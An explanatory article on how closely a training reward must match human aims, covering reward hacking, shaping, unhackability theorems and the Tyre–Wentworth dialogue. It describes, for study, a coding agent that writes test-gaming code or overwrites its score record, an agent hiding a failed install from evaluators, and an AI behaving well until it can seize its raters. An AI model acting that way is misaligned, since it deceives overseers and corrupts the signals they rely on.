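# How closely a training reward must match what people want

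## What a training reward is and what it is supposed to match

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Engineers have used it to build game-playing programs and robot controllers, and developers of large language models use it to train chat assistants and coding agents.

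People can rarely express what they want from such a program as a number, so developers train it on a stand-in, such as a test score or a prediction of how a human would rate the result. A program that becomes very good at raising the stand-in may do what people wanted, or it may raise it in ways nobody wanted. Researchers have proposed several very different standards for how closely the stand-in must match the real aim. Some would reject almost every reward in use, while others would accept a reward that is badly wrong in some cases.

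### States, actions and return

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, the program (the agent) takes an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. For a coding agent, the state includes the files in a code repository and the output of the commands the agent has run, and an action is an edit or a command. A policy is a rule or trained model that chooses an action in each state, possibly at random with fixed probabilities. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of state and action.

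An action can pay off, or do damage, many steps later, so training aims at the return, which is reward summed over time. Most work discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 3.5 today.

The same quantity has a second form. Run a policy many times and record the share of its time that it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less by the same discount. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the standard name for this set of shares, the occupancy measure. Once the return is rescaled by the factor 1 − γ, it is a weighted average:

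return of a policy = sum, over all states and actions, of (share of time × reward)

A policy that spends 70 percent of its time where the reward is 1 and 30 percent where the reward is 4 has a return of 0.7 + 1.2 = 1.9. Suppose the reward in one state is too high by 50. This error doesn't affect the return of a policy that never enters the state, but it makes the return 5 too high for a policy that spends a tenth of its time there. The harm an error can do therefore depends on how often the policy enters the affected state, and training changes how often that happens because it moves the policy towards whatever has high reward.

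All of this describes how reward shapes a policy during training. Whether the trained agent itself aims at reward is a separate question. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that it generally will not.

### True utility, human-expected utility and proxy reward

True utility, written U, is how good an outcome is by the standards of the people the AI is meant to serve. Technical papers usually call it the "true reward". It is an idealization, since no instrument measures it and nobody has written it down in full. It also assumes we have settled whose wishes count and how to weigh them against each other. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) leaves that question out of scope and considers a single agent that serves a single user.

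Human-expected utility is the utility a human evaluator expects an outcome to have, given what they can see and what they know. It differs from true utility where the evaluator's view is incomplete. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a software agent that tries to install graphics drivers for a user. The installation fails, and the agent can either leave the error message on the screen or redirect it so that the evaluator never sees it.

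Suppose a working installation is worth 10 and a broken one 0, and an evaluator who sees a clean log thinks it 80 percent likely that the installation worked. If the installation fails and the log shows the error, the true utility and the human-expected utility are both 0. If the log hides the error, the true utility is still 0, but the human-expected utility is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Lang and colleagues call this difference the overestimation error. It would disappear on average if the evaluator knew exactly which policy had produced the log and reasoned perfectly about it, but they describe this case as unrealistic.

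Proxy reward, written R, is the number actually used in training, which only approximates true utility. Sometimes a hand-written rule computes it, by counting the tests that a piece of code passes, for instance. In other cases it comes from a reward model, a neural network trained on human judgements. A common recipe shows evaluators two pieces of behaviour at a time and asks which is better. The standard analysis assumes that an evaluator picks the first with probability

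1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

where the gap is the difference between the returns the evaluator expects from the two and β sets how reliably the evaluator picks the better one. A gap of zero gives even odds, and a large gap makes the choice nearly certain. Since the frequency of each choice reveals the size of the gap, enough comparisons determine the whole return function, apart from a constant that affects no decision.

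If evaluators see everything, that procedure recovers the true return. Lang and colleagues show that when evaluators see only part of what happened, it recovers the human-expected return instead, at least if each state always produces the same observation. A reward model can be wrong because it mispredicts the evaluator or because the evaluator misjudges the outcome. More comparisons help with the first problem, but they don't help an evaluator who cannot see that the installation failed.

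### Why training uses a proxy

Games were convenient early test beds because they come with a score or a clear winner. Tasks such as answering email or running a business have neither, and Leike and colleagues point out that the objective there exists only in the user's intentions, which the user may grasp only implicitly. Their case for reward models assumes that, for many tasks, people can judge an outcome more easily than they can produce it. For example, a person who could not write a good research paper may still recognize one. Reward models also reduce the amount of human grading needed. An agent could take weeks of real-time play to learn one Atari game, far more than a person could grade step by step, but a reward model can grade every step after learning from a modest sample of human judgements.

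A reward written by hand can also fail to match what people want. In an example from Laidlaw and colleagues, a reward for a self-driving car would have to cover arrival time, passenger comfort, traffic law and more, and someone would have to measure and weight each of these. Designers simplify instead, with ordinary behaviour in mind. For a system that steers a few autonomous cars to ease traffic, a designer might reward average vehicle speed, although the real aim is to shorten everyone's commute. This is a reasonable choice because higher speeds go with shorter commutes among typical human drivers, but the link may not hold once a trained policy finds unusual ways to raise average speed.

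OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route. Instead of finishing the course, the agent circled in a lagoon and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire and hit other boats, but the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

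### A coding agent with five outcomes

In an invented example, a company trains an agent to repair bugs. On each task, the agent receives a repository with one bug. When the agent stops, an automatic scorer runs a set of tests and records a number, which the training algorithm uses as the reward. Each task ends in one of five outcomes, and the return is the number recorded for that outcome.

| Outcome | True utility (U) | Proxy reward (R) | R − U |
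|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial fix | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Full fix | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Code that only satisfies the tests | −5 | 10 | +15 |
| Altered score record | −20 | 100 | +120 |

The full fix loses a point because one outdated test still requires the old, faulty behaviour. Code that only satisfies the tests checks for the test inputs and returns the expected answers, including the outdated one. Its true utility is lower than that of doing nothing, because the bug remains and the passing tests now hide it. In the last outcome, the agent leaves the code alone and writes 100 into the score record, leaving the company with a bug and a record it cannot trust.

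If an agent can bring about only the first three outcomes, the highest reward it can get is 9, for the full fix, which also has the highest true utility. An agent that maximizes R therefore does exactly what the company wants, even though R differs from U. Its regret, meaning the true utility lost by optimizing the proxy instead of following the best available policy, is zero.

If the agent then becomes skilled enough to write code that only satisfies the tests, the highest reward is now 10, for an outcome with a true utility of −5. The full fix is still available and has a true utility of 10, so the regret is 15. If the agent also gains write access to the score record, the highest reward is 100, the true utility of the chosen outcome is −20, and the regret rises to 30.

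The same reward function worked well for the company with one agent and badly with a more capable one, so calling a reward "good enough" is incomplete without specifying what the AI can do and what it has access to. The size of the errors alone is a poor guide. The scorer could overrate the partial fix by 3 points, giving it 8, and the three-outcome agent would still choose the full fix. But the test-satisfying code needs to score only one point more than the full fix to become the best-rewarded choice.

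Choosing either of the last two outcomes is reward hacking, which means getting high proxy reward through behaviour that has low true utility. Leike and colleagues distinguish two forms, reward gaming and reward tampering. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, as with the test-satisfying code, and the remedy is a better reward function. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. Better tests would not stop an agent that can edit the score record, so the company would have to secure the record. Leike and colleagues cite the video game Super Mario World as a case where tampering is possible in principle, because a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game and could use it to change the score.

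There is less agreement on how poor the behaviour must be to count as hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are any two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare the result with a reference policy, the policy before optimization, on whose behaviour the developers checked the reward. They count it as hacking when optimizing the proxy leaves true utility lower than the reference policy had achieved. If the coding agent began by producing partial fixes, worth 5, then a move to test-satisfying code is hacking under both definitions. Suppose instead that training led it to a sixth outcome worth 7, because the scorer rated that outcome above the full fix. R and U would be hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, and the regret would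 be 3, but Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this hacking, since the company is better off than when it started. They also require that R was a reasonable proxy to begin with. Optimizing R = −U would lower true utility, but it would not count as hacking because such a reward never approximated U.

### Four candidate standards

Alignment researchers use the term outer alignment for the property that doing well by the training reward would mean doing what people want, and they dispute its exact definition. Four standards for the match between R and U are in play:

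1. Agreement everywhere: R matches U in every possible state, so that no policy of any kind can gain reward while losing true utility.
2. Agreement on reachable states: R matches U in every situation that some policy within the AI's actual abilities and access could bring about, whatever R may be elsewhere.
3. No predictable divergence on reachable states: R may differ from U in those situations, provided that the AI's own information does not let it expect the gaps and so steer towards them.
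4. Correlation on a reference policy: across the states and actions that the reference policy visits, higher R tends to go with higher U.

R can match U in several senses. The strictest is that their numbers are identical, which is more than anyone needs, since doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to the return of every policy, doesn't change which policies are preferred. A weaker sense is that R and U put all policies in the same order, and a still weaker one is that they have the same best policy. For the agent with three outcomes, the reward in the table has the right best outcome but not the right numbers. The strict senses are hard to satisfy. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost no useful proxy can pass their test when every randomized policy is included.

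A reward that agrees with U everywhere also agrees on the reachable states, and where R and U agree there is no gap to predict. Correlation on a reference policy is a different kind of requirement, because it concerns what an earlier policy did rather than what a trained AI could do. Laidlaw and colleagues count this as an advantage because it fits how designers choose proxies. Their definition lets R and U differ by any amount in states the reference policy rarely or never visits, and they rely on other means to keep the trained policy away from those states. Leike and colleagues go further and ask that a reward model be accurate even on states the agent has never visited, so that it can steer the agent towards good states and away from bad ones. If the company's reference policy has produced only the first three outcomes, a check on its work can show close agreement between R and U without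 revealing the errors of 15 and 120 in the other two.

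## Asking for agreement everywhere

The strictest standard for a training reward requires the proxy reward R to match the true utility U in every possible state, including states that no AI may ever enter. The useful form of this standard compares how R and U rank policies rather than the numbers they assign. If a change of policy raises the return under R, it must not lower the return under U. If a reward meets this condition for all policies, developers can train an AI of any ability on it as hard as they like, without having to predict what the AI will learn to do.

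### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one of them. Adding a constant to the reward for each step also leaves the best policy unchanged if all policies run for the same number of steps, but can change it if the agent decides when to stop. For example, a coding agent that received an extra point for each command could collect points by running commands that do nothing.

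The paper's main result concerns shaping, or adding extra rewards to guide an agent during training. Shaping helps when the real reward arrives only at the end of a long task, but it can also change which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 points at a goal. The designer then adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back. An agent with unlimited time does better by riding back and forth than by reaching the goal. In a real case that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported in 1998, an agent that was rewarded for driving towards the goal but not penalized for driving away rode in circles around the starting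 point.

Ng and colleagues' remedy is potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to a next state s′, the designer adds this term to the reward:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose there is no discounting (γ = 1) and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back now loses 4, so the round trip loses 2 points, as it did under the original reward.

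The same cancellation happens along any route. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the shaping terms add this to its return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Here γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). After T steps, only the two ends of the chain are left:

−Φ(s₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T)

The second term is zero if the task ends in a state with zero potential. If the task never ends, discounting shrinks the term towards zero, provided that the potential is bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, so shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states the guarantee for potentials that do not change over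 time, so that Φ(s₁), for instance, has the same value both times it appears. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the added constant as a special case of shaping in which every state has the same potential.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other added term may make a worse policy come out best unless the designer knows more about the environment. For a known environment, *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that an added term preserves the ranking of policies under every possible original reward if and only if all policies would earn the same return from that term alone. Some other changes are also safe only when the environment is known. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that the reward for an impossible transition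 can take any value. If an action can lead to several next states, the designer can also raise the reward for one and lower it for another, as long as the action's average reward stays the same.

Two reward functions can differ at every step and still rank all policies identically. An auditor who compares the values of R and U at each step can therefore reject a good reward, so the comparison has to use returns.

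### Unhackable rewards

In their paper on reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues count two rewards as unhackable only if the rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders. Agreement on the best policy alone is not enough, because training often stops short of the best policy, and a better training method can then change the agent's behaviour abruptly. For this reason, they make no assumption about the path that training takes.

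Under this definition, R may give two policies the same return when U does not, or the other way round. A reward that gives all policies the same return, which the paper calls trivial, is therefore unhackable with respect to any U, though it is useless for training. A reward that ranks all policies exactly as U does is also unhackable. A designer would like something in between, a proxy that is simpler than U and ties some policies that U ranks differently, but never reverses U's ranking of any two.

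Skalse and colleagues proved that no such proxy exists if the policies include all randomized ones. Their proof uses the visit-weighted form of the return, which is linear in state visits. If an agent tosses a weighted coin at the start of each task to choose between two policies, its state visits are a weighted average of theirs, so its return is the same weighted average of their returns under both R and U.

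The coding agent from the earlier example shows how this produces a reversal. Suppose it can bring about only the three harmless outcomes: no change (worth 0 under both U and R), a partial fix (5 under both) and a full fix (10 under U, 9 under R). R and U rank these outcomes in the same order. But the agent can also mix them:

| Policy | True utility (U) | Proxy reward (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Partial fix on every task | 5 | 5 |
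| Full fix on 53% of tasks, no change on the rest | 5.3 | 4.77 |

R ranks the partial fix higher and U ranks the mixture higher, so the pair is hackable. The single missing point on the full fix is enough to cause this.

The general argument, for policies that can remember the coin toss, has the same form:

1. Suppose R and U are unhackable and neither is trivial. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both. In the example these are the full fix and no change.
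2. Under U, any other policy has the same return as some coin-toss mixture of the best and the worst. Call the weight on the best policy α, and let β be the corresponding weight under R. For the partial fix, α is 5/10, or 50 percent, and β is 5/9, or about 56 percent.
3. If α and β differ, take a mixture whose weight lies halfway between them, here about 53 percent. It beats the policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, which contradicts the assumption that R and U are unhackable.
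4. So α equals β for every policy, and R and U rank all policies identically.

Equal weights also mean that the returns under R are the returns under U multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Apart from trivial rewards, then, the only proxies that pass are those that rescale and shift U's returns in this harmless way.

Many trained policies choose each action from the current state alone, so they can't remember the result of a coin toss. In a hallway, tossing a coin once and then walking steadily left or right is very different from tossing it again at every step. Skalse and colleagues therefore give another argument for these policies. If training can slightly raise or lower each action probability, it can shift the policy's visits slightly in every possible direction. Some of these directions raise R and lower U, unless R and U rank policies identically or one of them is trivial.

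The same reasoning applies to any set of policies that leaves room for small changes to a policy. It covers the set of all policies whose proxy return is within a small distance of the maximum, so the theorem still applies if a developer considers only well-trained policies. It also covers policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state but occasionally explore.

### Finite sets of policies

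The result changes if the agent can choose from only finitely many policies, as when there are finitely many states and actions, the agent never randomizes, and its choice depends only on the current state. Skalse and colleagues proved that if at least two of the policies behave differently, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. They construct one by gradually changing the true reward towards a reward that would reverse the order of some pair of policies, and they stop when a pair first ties. A pair must tie before it can reverse, and the definition permits ties.

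The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is worth 1, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much. A proxy can also ignore differences in value between rooms. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the designer can just count clean rooms, since any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, counting rooms fails, because the attic and the bedroom together are worth only 2.5.

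These successes depend on the robot never randomizing. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, returns 0.5 under both the true reward and the proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, returns 1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy, so the two rewards rank these two policies in opposite orders.

For the coding agent, R meets the standard if the agent must pick one of the three harmless outcomes and stick to it. R fails if the agent can also write code that only satisfies the tests, because R ranks that above the full fix. Limiting the policies considered can therefore make the standard attainable, and a standard that covers only reachable states relies on such a limit.

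### How much the theorem rules out

Skalse and colleagues call their definition strict, and "arguably too strict". A single reversed pair makes two rewards hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find it. The definition also treats behaviour with high U and low R the same as the reverse, although the former is usually less of a worry because training on R is unlikely to find it. Their example is that an agent won't solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They make an exception for simple behaviour with high U and low R, which could appear early in training and lead developers to trust the proxy. True utility could then fall as training continued.

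One relaxation they suggest is to ignore reversals that lower true utility by less than some chosen amount. Suppose the company sets this tolerance at 1 point. With the three harmless outcomes, every reversal lowers true utility by less than 0.56 points, even if the agent randomizes, so R passes. Once the agent can write code that only satisfies the tests, switching to it from the full fix lowers true utility by 15 points, so R fails. In this example, the relaxed standard separates the case where R is harmless from the case where it is harmful, which the strict standard doesn't do if the agent can randomize.

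Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking, but they conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using such rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. The theorem also counts against the common hope that a reward for a narrow task could be safe without covering everything else people care about. If U includes those other concerns and the agent can randomize, the narrow reward and U will be hackable.

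Showing that a real reward meets the standard is much harder than showing that it fails, because a single pair of policies ranked in the wrong order is enough to show failure. To establish agreement, an auditor would need to know U for every state, and no sample of ratings covers states that nobody has seen. Skalse and colleagues released software that lists the possible rankings and simplifications, but it needs a complete description of the environment and a given set of policies. The amount of information needed to specify a safe reward is another obstacle.

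### Yudkowsky's claim about human raters

The theorem shows that almost any proxy misranks some policies, but it doesn't show that those policies are dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that they are dangerous when the reward comes from human judgement and a sufficiently powerful AI optimizes it. One reason he gives in *AGI Ruin* for expecting disaster from advanced AI is that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors".

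Systematic errors are worse than random ones because more data does not remove them. If each rater's score is off by about 3 points at random, the average of 100 independent scores is off by only about 0.3. But if the raters see nothing except test results, they will all overrate code that only satisfies the tests. If they overrate it by 15 points, the average stays 15 points too high however many raters the company hires. A better reward model doesn't help either, because the most accurate prediction of the scores includes the raters' mistakes. Yudkowsky concludes that a system that learns faithfully from human feedback ends up with a wrong description of what humans want.

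He adds that the reward signal isn't a reliable record of whether an action was good, because an AI can also produce a high signal by deceiving or replacing the people who generate it. In his webcam example, nobody knows how to score the images so that a high score guarantees the safety of people outside the picture.

Yudkowsky concludes that an AI would kill its human operators if it perfectly learned and perfectly maximized the rewards they assign. This claim is about what would earn the highest rewards, and it does not imply that training would produce an AI that seeks them. Elsewhere in the same list, he argues that training on an exact objective does not by itself create an AI that pursues that objective.

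### Tyre and Wentworth on approximate rewards

Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, who both write about AI alignment, discussed this claim in a 2023 dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. Tyre accepted that ratings contain systematic errors, but suggested that a reward model that is wrong in some places should lose value in those places. It was unclear to Tyre why the model had to be accurate in every domain to avoid killing everyone.

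Wentworth replied that the word "bias" wrongly suggests that human ratings are nearly right, and that in many situations they are spectacularly far from what people want. A reward can be a little off, but it has to be roughly right everywhere. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimize it. Wentworth attributes this to rewards that are badly wrong in some region, not to small inaccuracies.

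Tyre offered a counterexample. At 20, Tyre tried to maximize the number of pages read per day and drifted towards lighter books. This looked like a failure of approximation, since light books are an ordinary case. Whether it was one depends on what counts as an approximation. Tyre suggested defining it as an error that never exceeds some reasonably sized constant C. The page count may not meet that definition, since it could overstate the value of an easy book by a wide margin.

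Wentworth's claim can be proved briefly using Tyre's definition. Suppose the return under R is within C of the return under U for every outcome. The outcome with the highest R has a U of at least its R minus C. Its R is at least as high as the R of the outcome with the highest U, which is at least that outcome's U minus C. The agent's regret is therefore at most 2C. With the three harmless outcomes, the largest error is 1, so the regret can't exceed 2, and it is actually zero. With all five outcomes, the largest error is 120, for the altered score record, so the limit on the regret is 240, which is too high to be reassuring.

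The five outcomes also show what is wrong with Tyre's opening suggestion. R is accurate to within a point on three of them. If the agent chose among all five at random, the other two would do damage only when it chose them. But an agent that maximizes R chooses the altered score record every time, because that outcome has the highest reward, so the loss isn't confined to a few tasks.

Wentworth's condition is sufficient, but a reward can be harmless without meeting it. Suppose the agent can alter the score record but can't write code that only satisfies the tests, and the scorer gives the altered record 8 points instead of 100. The error is still 28, but an agent that reliably maximizes R chooses the full fix, which scores 9. Wentworth conceded exceptions of this general kind. A reward can sometimes be more wrong about outcomes that both R and U rate very low, depending on the environment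 and on how capable the optimizer is.

Both qualifications matter for the coding agent. An agent too weak to find the full fix would prefer altering the record, which earns 8, to a partial fix, which earns 5. The environment matters too. Suppose R gives −50 both for corrupting one file and for deleting the whole repository. This does no harm while the agent has better options, but if a fault ever leaves it with only these two, R gives it no reason to avoid deleting the repository.

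A commenter on the dialogue raised a different objection to the claim that hard optimization is fatal. If the proxy is true utility plus an independent error, and extremely high utilities are more common than equally extreme errors, then selecting for a very high proxy also selects for very high utility. Another commenter doubted that errors in a misspecified reward are independent of utility. They are not independent in the coding example, where the two outcomes with the highest R also have the lowest U.

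Wentworth began with everyday cases to show that human ratings are far off in places. Wentworth recalled that queues took up 95 percent of a day at a theme park but only about 30 percent of the memory of it. People also underestimate how much a daily commute affects their happiness. Wentworth thought mild optimization of such ratings would give people lives that look good but feel disappointing. The lethal cases come from a stronger AI that has learned to aim at the rating process. It might stage whatever the raters' cameras see, lock the raters into mechanical suits that press the approval button, or fill the ratings database with approvals.

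Tyre objected that training would punish such plans, because the real raters would mark down an AI that seized simulated raters. Wentworth answered that an AI with an accurate model of its training would understand this, and would behave well in simulation because the real raters could still punish it. Wentworth argued that the same aim would favour seizing the real raters once the AI could do so. Tyre still thought that an AI might learn a simple aversion to harming people before it could model its raters, and might keep that aversion. By the end Tyre accepted Wentworth's argument only tentatively, and expected advanced AI to turn out strange in ways neither of them had predicted.

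They agreed that this particular problem would largely disappear if the raters knew everything. Tyre then asked whether it would be enough for raters to know everything the AI knows. Such a rater would recognize code that only satisfies the tests, because the AI that wrote it knows what it does. Wentworth answered "maybe". Raters who can see everything the AI has thought about will still miss a harm it never considered, and training could favour harmful habits that don't involve any thought about the harm.

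## How small errors become large losses

Almost every proxy reward ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, but many such mistakes are harmless. To judge a reward, a designer also needs to know how much true utility an agent could lose by optimizing it. In three mathematical models, a reward that looks nearly right leads a strong optimizer to a very bad outcome. Each model depends on specific assumptions about the agent's environment, which real tasks meet to very different degrees.

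### Leaving out something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), study a reward that counts only some of the things people care about. They describe the world as a list of numbers called attributes. True utility U rises whenever any attribute rises, but the proxy reward R depends on only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so raising one eventually means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The agent changes the world gradually to make R as large as possible.

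One example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. In the simulation, the designers' overall utility, U, rose at first and later fell below its starting level. It ended below that level whichever two of the four attributes the reward counted.

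As a smaller example, suppose U is revenue plus well-being, but the reward counts only revenue. Because users' attention is limited, well-being falls as revenue rises, and equals 100 − revenue²/20.

| Revenue (R) | Well-being | True utility (U) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 95 | 105 |
| 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 60 | −80 | −20 |
| 100 | −400 | −300 |

The first 10 units of revenue are worth having. After that, the loss of well-being from each unit outweighs the benefit of the revenue, but R keeps rising and the agent continues. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent ever settles in one state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the agent could still move resources from it to something the reward counts.

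They also prove when this must end badly, and two conditions matter. One is that trading one attribute for another must eventually lose more utility than it gains. For any level of utility, the set of possible states with at least that much utility must be compact, which here means roughly that it doesn't extend forever in any direction. Diminishing returns are usually enough to meet this condition. But if each unit of revenue always reduced well-being by exactly one unit, U would stay at 100 however far the agent went, and omitting well-being from the reward would do no harm.

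The other condition is that an omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. If well-being in the table cannot fall below 0, revenue and U both stop at about 45. If well-being can fall to −400, U falls to −300. When the first condition holds, optimizing any reward that omits an attribute will take U below any chosen level if an omitted attribute's floor is low enough, whatever optimization method the agent uses. A designer can therefore ask which valued things a reward leaves out, which of them compete for resources with the things it includes, and how far each could fall.

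### Counting everything with the wrong weights

Adding the missing attributes may not be enough. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) cite Neth's criticism that the omitted-attributes model covers too few kinds of proxy, since a simplified reward could still respond to every attribute. They therefore study rewards that rise with every attribute, as U does, but trade the attributes off at rates different from U's.

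In the revenue example, suppose R counts both attributes but gives revenue five times its proper weight. R is then highest when revenue is 50 and well-being is −25, so U is 25 instead of its maximum of 105. If R gives revenue only twice its proper weight, the agent chooses a revenue of 20, and U is 5 points below its maximum.

The worst case depends on the frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the possible states are bounded, some reward of this kind will drive U down to a given level if and only if a state on the frontier has a U that low. In their example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some rewards that increase with both are highest when the agent gives up all customer satisfaction to serve more meals.

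Cross and colleagues also consider a reward that is accurate almost everywhere. They let the state of the world vary continuously, and accept a reward if it rarely differs from U by more than a small tolerance on randomly sampled states. No matter how strict the test is, some reward passes it and still has its maximum at the worst possible state. They build one by adding a very narrow spike to U at that state. Random samples will rarely land on the spike, but a strong optimizer will find it. They concede that this reward is unnatural. Their theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one. Estimating that would require a probability distribution over proxies, which their model doesn't include.

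### Remedies for an incomplete reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an incomplete reward is useful under certain restrictions, if utility and resource costs also vary smoothly and have suitable curvature. If the agent can keep every attribute the reward omits at its starting level, the designer can define the reward R as the utility U with those attributes fixed. Every gain in R is then an equal gain in U. In practice, the agent would have to avoid disturbing a large number of things that nobody has listed.

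People can also replace the reward at regular intervals or switch the agent off. These options guarantee nothing by themselves, because the agent might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the next update. The best guarantee against such an agent is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which wastes no resources and lowers the attributes its reward omits only to raise those it includes.

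People can then reward whatever currently yields the most utility per unit of resources. In the revenue example, one unit of attention spent on revenue yields 2 points of utility when revenue is 5, but only half a point when it is 20. A unit spent on well-being always yields 1 point. The reward should therefore count revenue until revenue reaches 10, and people should then stop the agent. If people keep updating the reward this way, U keeps rising as long as the agent changes the world slowly enough for them to react and doesn't interfere with the updates.

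Combining the two remedies gives a stronger result. At each update, people reward the attributes that yield the most and the least per unit of resources, and the agent trades these against each other while holding everything else fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best possible state, but it requires an agent that meets both restrictions, each of which they describe as a complex challenge to implement. People must also know which attribute matters most at the moment, although they never have to write down all of U.

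### Rewarding a step on the way

A reward can also go wrong by giving credit for progress. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, points out that the difference between means and ends is clear in chess. A player protects the queen only to win, so a designer can score a win as 1, a loss as −1 and every other position as 0. In most tasks means and ends are harder to separate, and shaping a reward to speed up training can blur the difference further.

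*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows the effect of a little misplaced credit in an environment with three states, where the agent can move or stay.

| State | True reward per step | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to move to the intermediate goal, with probability ε of success per step |
| Intermediate goal | −1 | Stay, or move to the final goal |
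| Final goal | M | Return to the common state |

A policy's score is its average reward per step over unlimited time. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, the best policy always moves. It spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the intermediate goal and one at the final goal, so it earns 99 points every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. The worst policy goes to the intermediate goal and stays there, earning −1 per step.

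Suppose the proxy gives 5 points for the intermediate goal instead of −1 and is correct everywhere else. Always moving earns 105 proxy points every 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying at the intermediate goal earns 5 per step. An agent that maximizes the proxy stays there forever, and its true reward averages −1 per step, the lowest possible.

Even 5 points is more than the failure requires. In an extended version of the paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) derive the exact condition. Staying wins if the proxy for the intermediate goal is higher than the proxy for the common state and also higher than

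(R(common) + ε × R(final)) / (1 + ε)

With these numbers the limit is 0.99, so an error of 2 points is enough, although the final goal is worth 100.

The error is small only compared with M. The agent can earn M just once every 102 steps on average, but it can collect the misplaced credit at every step. The result is consistent with the rule that regret is at most twice the largest error in return, because two points per step is more than the 0.97 that the best policy earns. An auditor should compare an error with the average return and check whether the agent can stay where the error occurs.

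The paper's general result concerns a proxy that mixes reward with value. The value of a state is the total future reward that the best policy can expect from it, measured relative to the long-run average. The intermediate goal has a reward of −1, but its value is almost as high as that of the final goal, which is only one step away. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from harmless rescaling, it equals

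(1 − β) × reward + β × value

For any fixed degree of conflation β, however slight, the agent provably gets stuck if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a β of just over 2 percent is enough.

Rewards learned from human choices can have this fault. The usual method assumes that people judge a clip of behaviour only by the rewards within it, but they also consider what is likely to happen next. A clip that ends beside the goal looks better than one that ends far away, even if neither contains any reward. Marklund and colleagues consider the case where people compare single steps from the same state, and the comparisons overlap enough to link all the states. With unlimited data, the usual method then learns the value function plus a constant, which is the most extreme form of conflation. In the three-state environment with ε = 0.01, the agent then gets stuck whenever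 M is more than about 1.01. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

Potential-based shaping avoids the problem by rewarding changes in value. Without discounting, an agent that stays in a valuable state gets no shaping reward.

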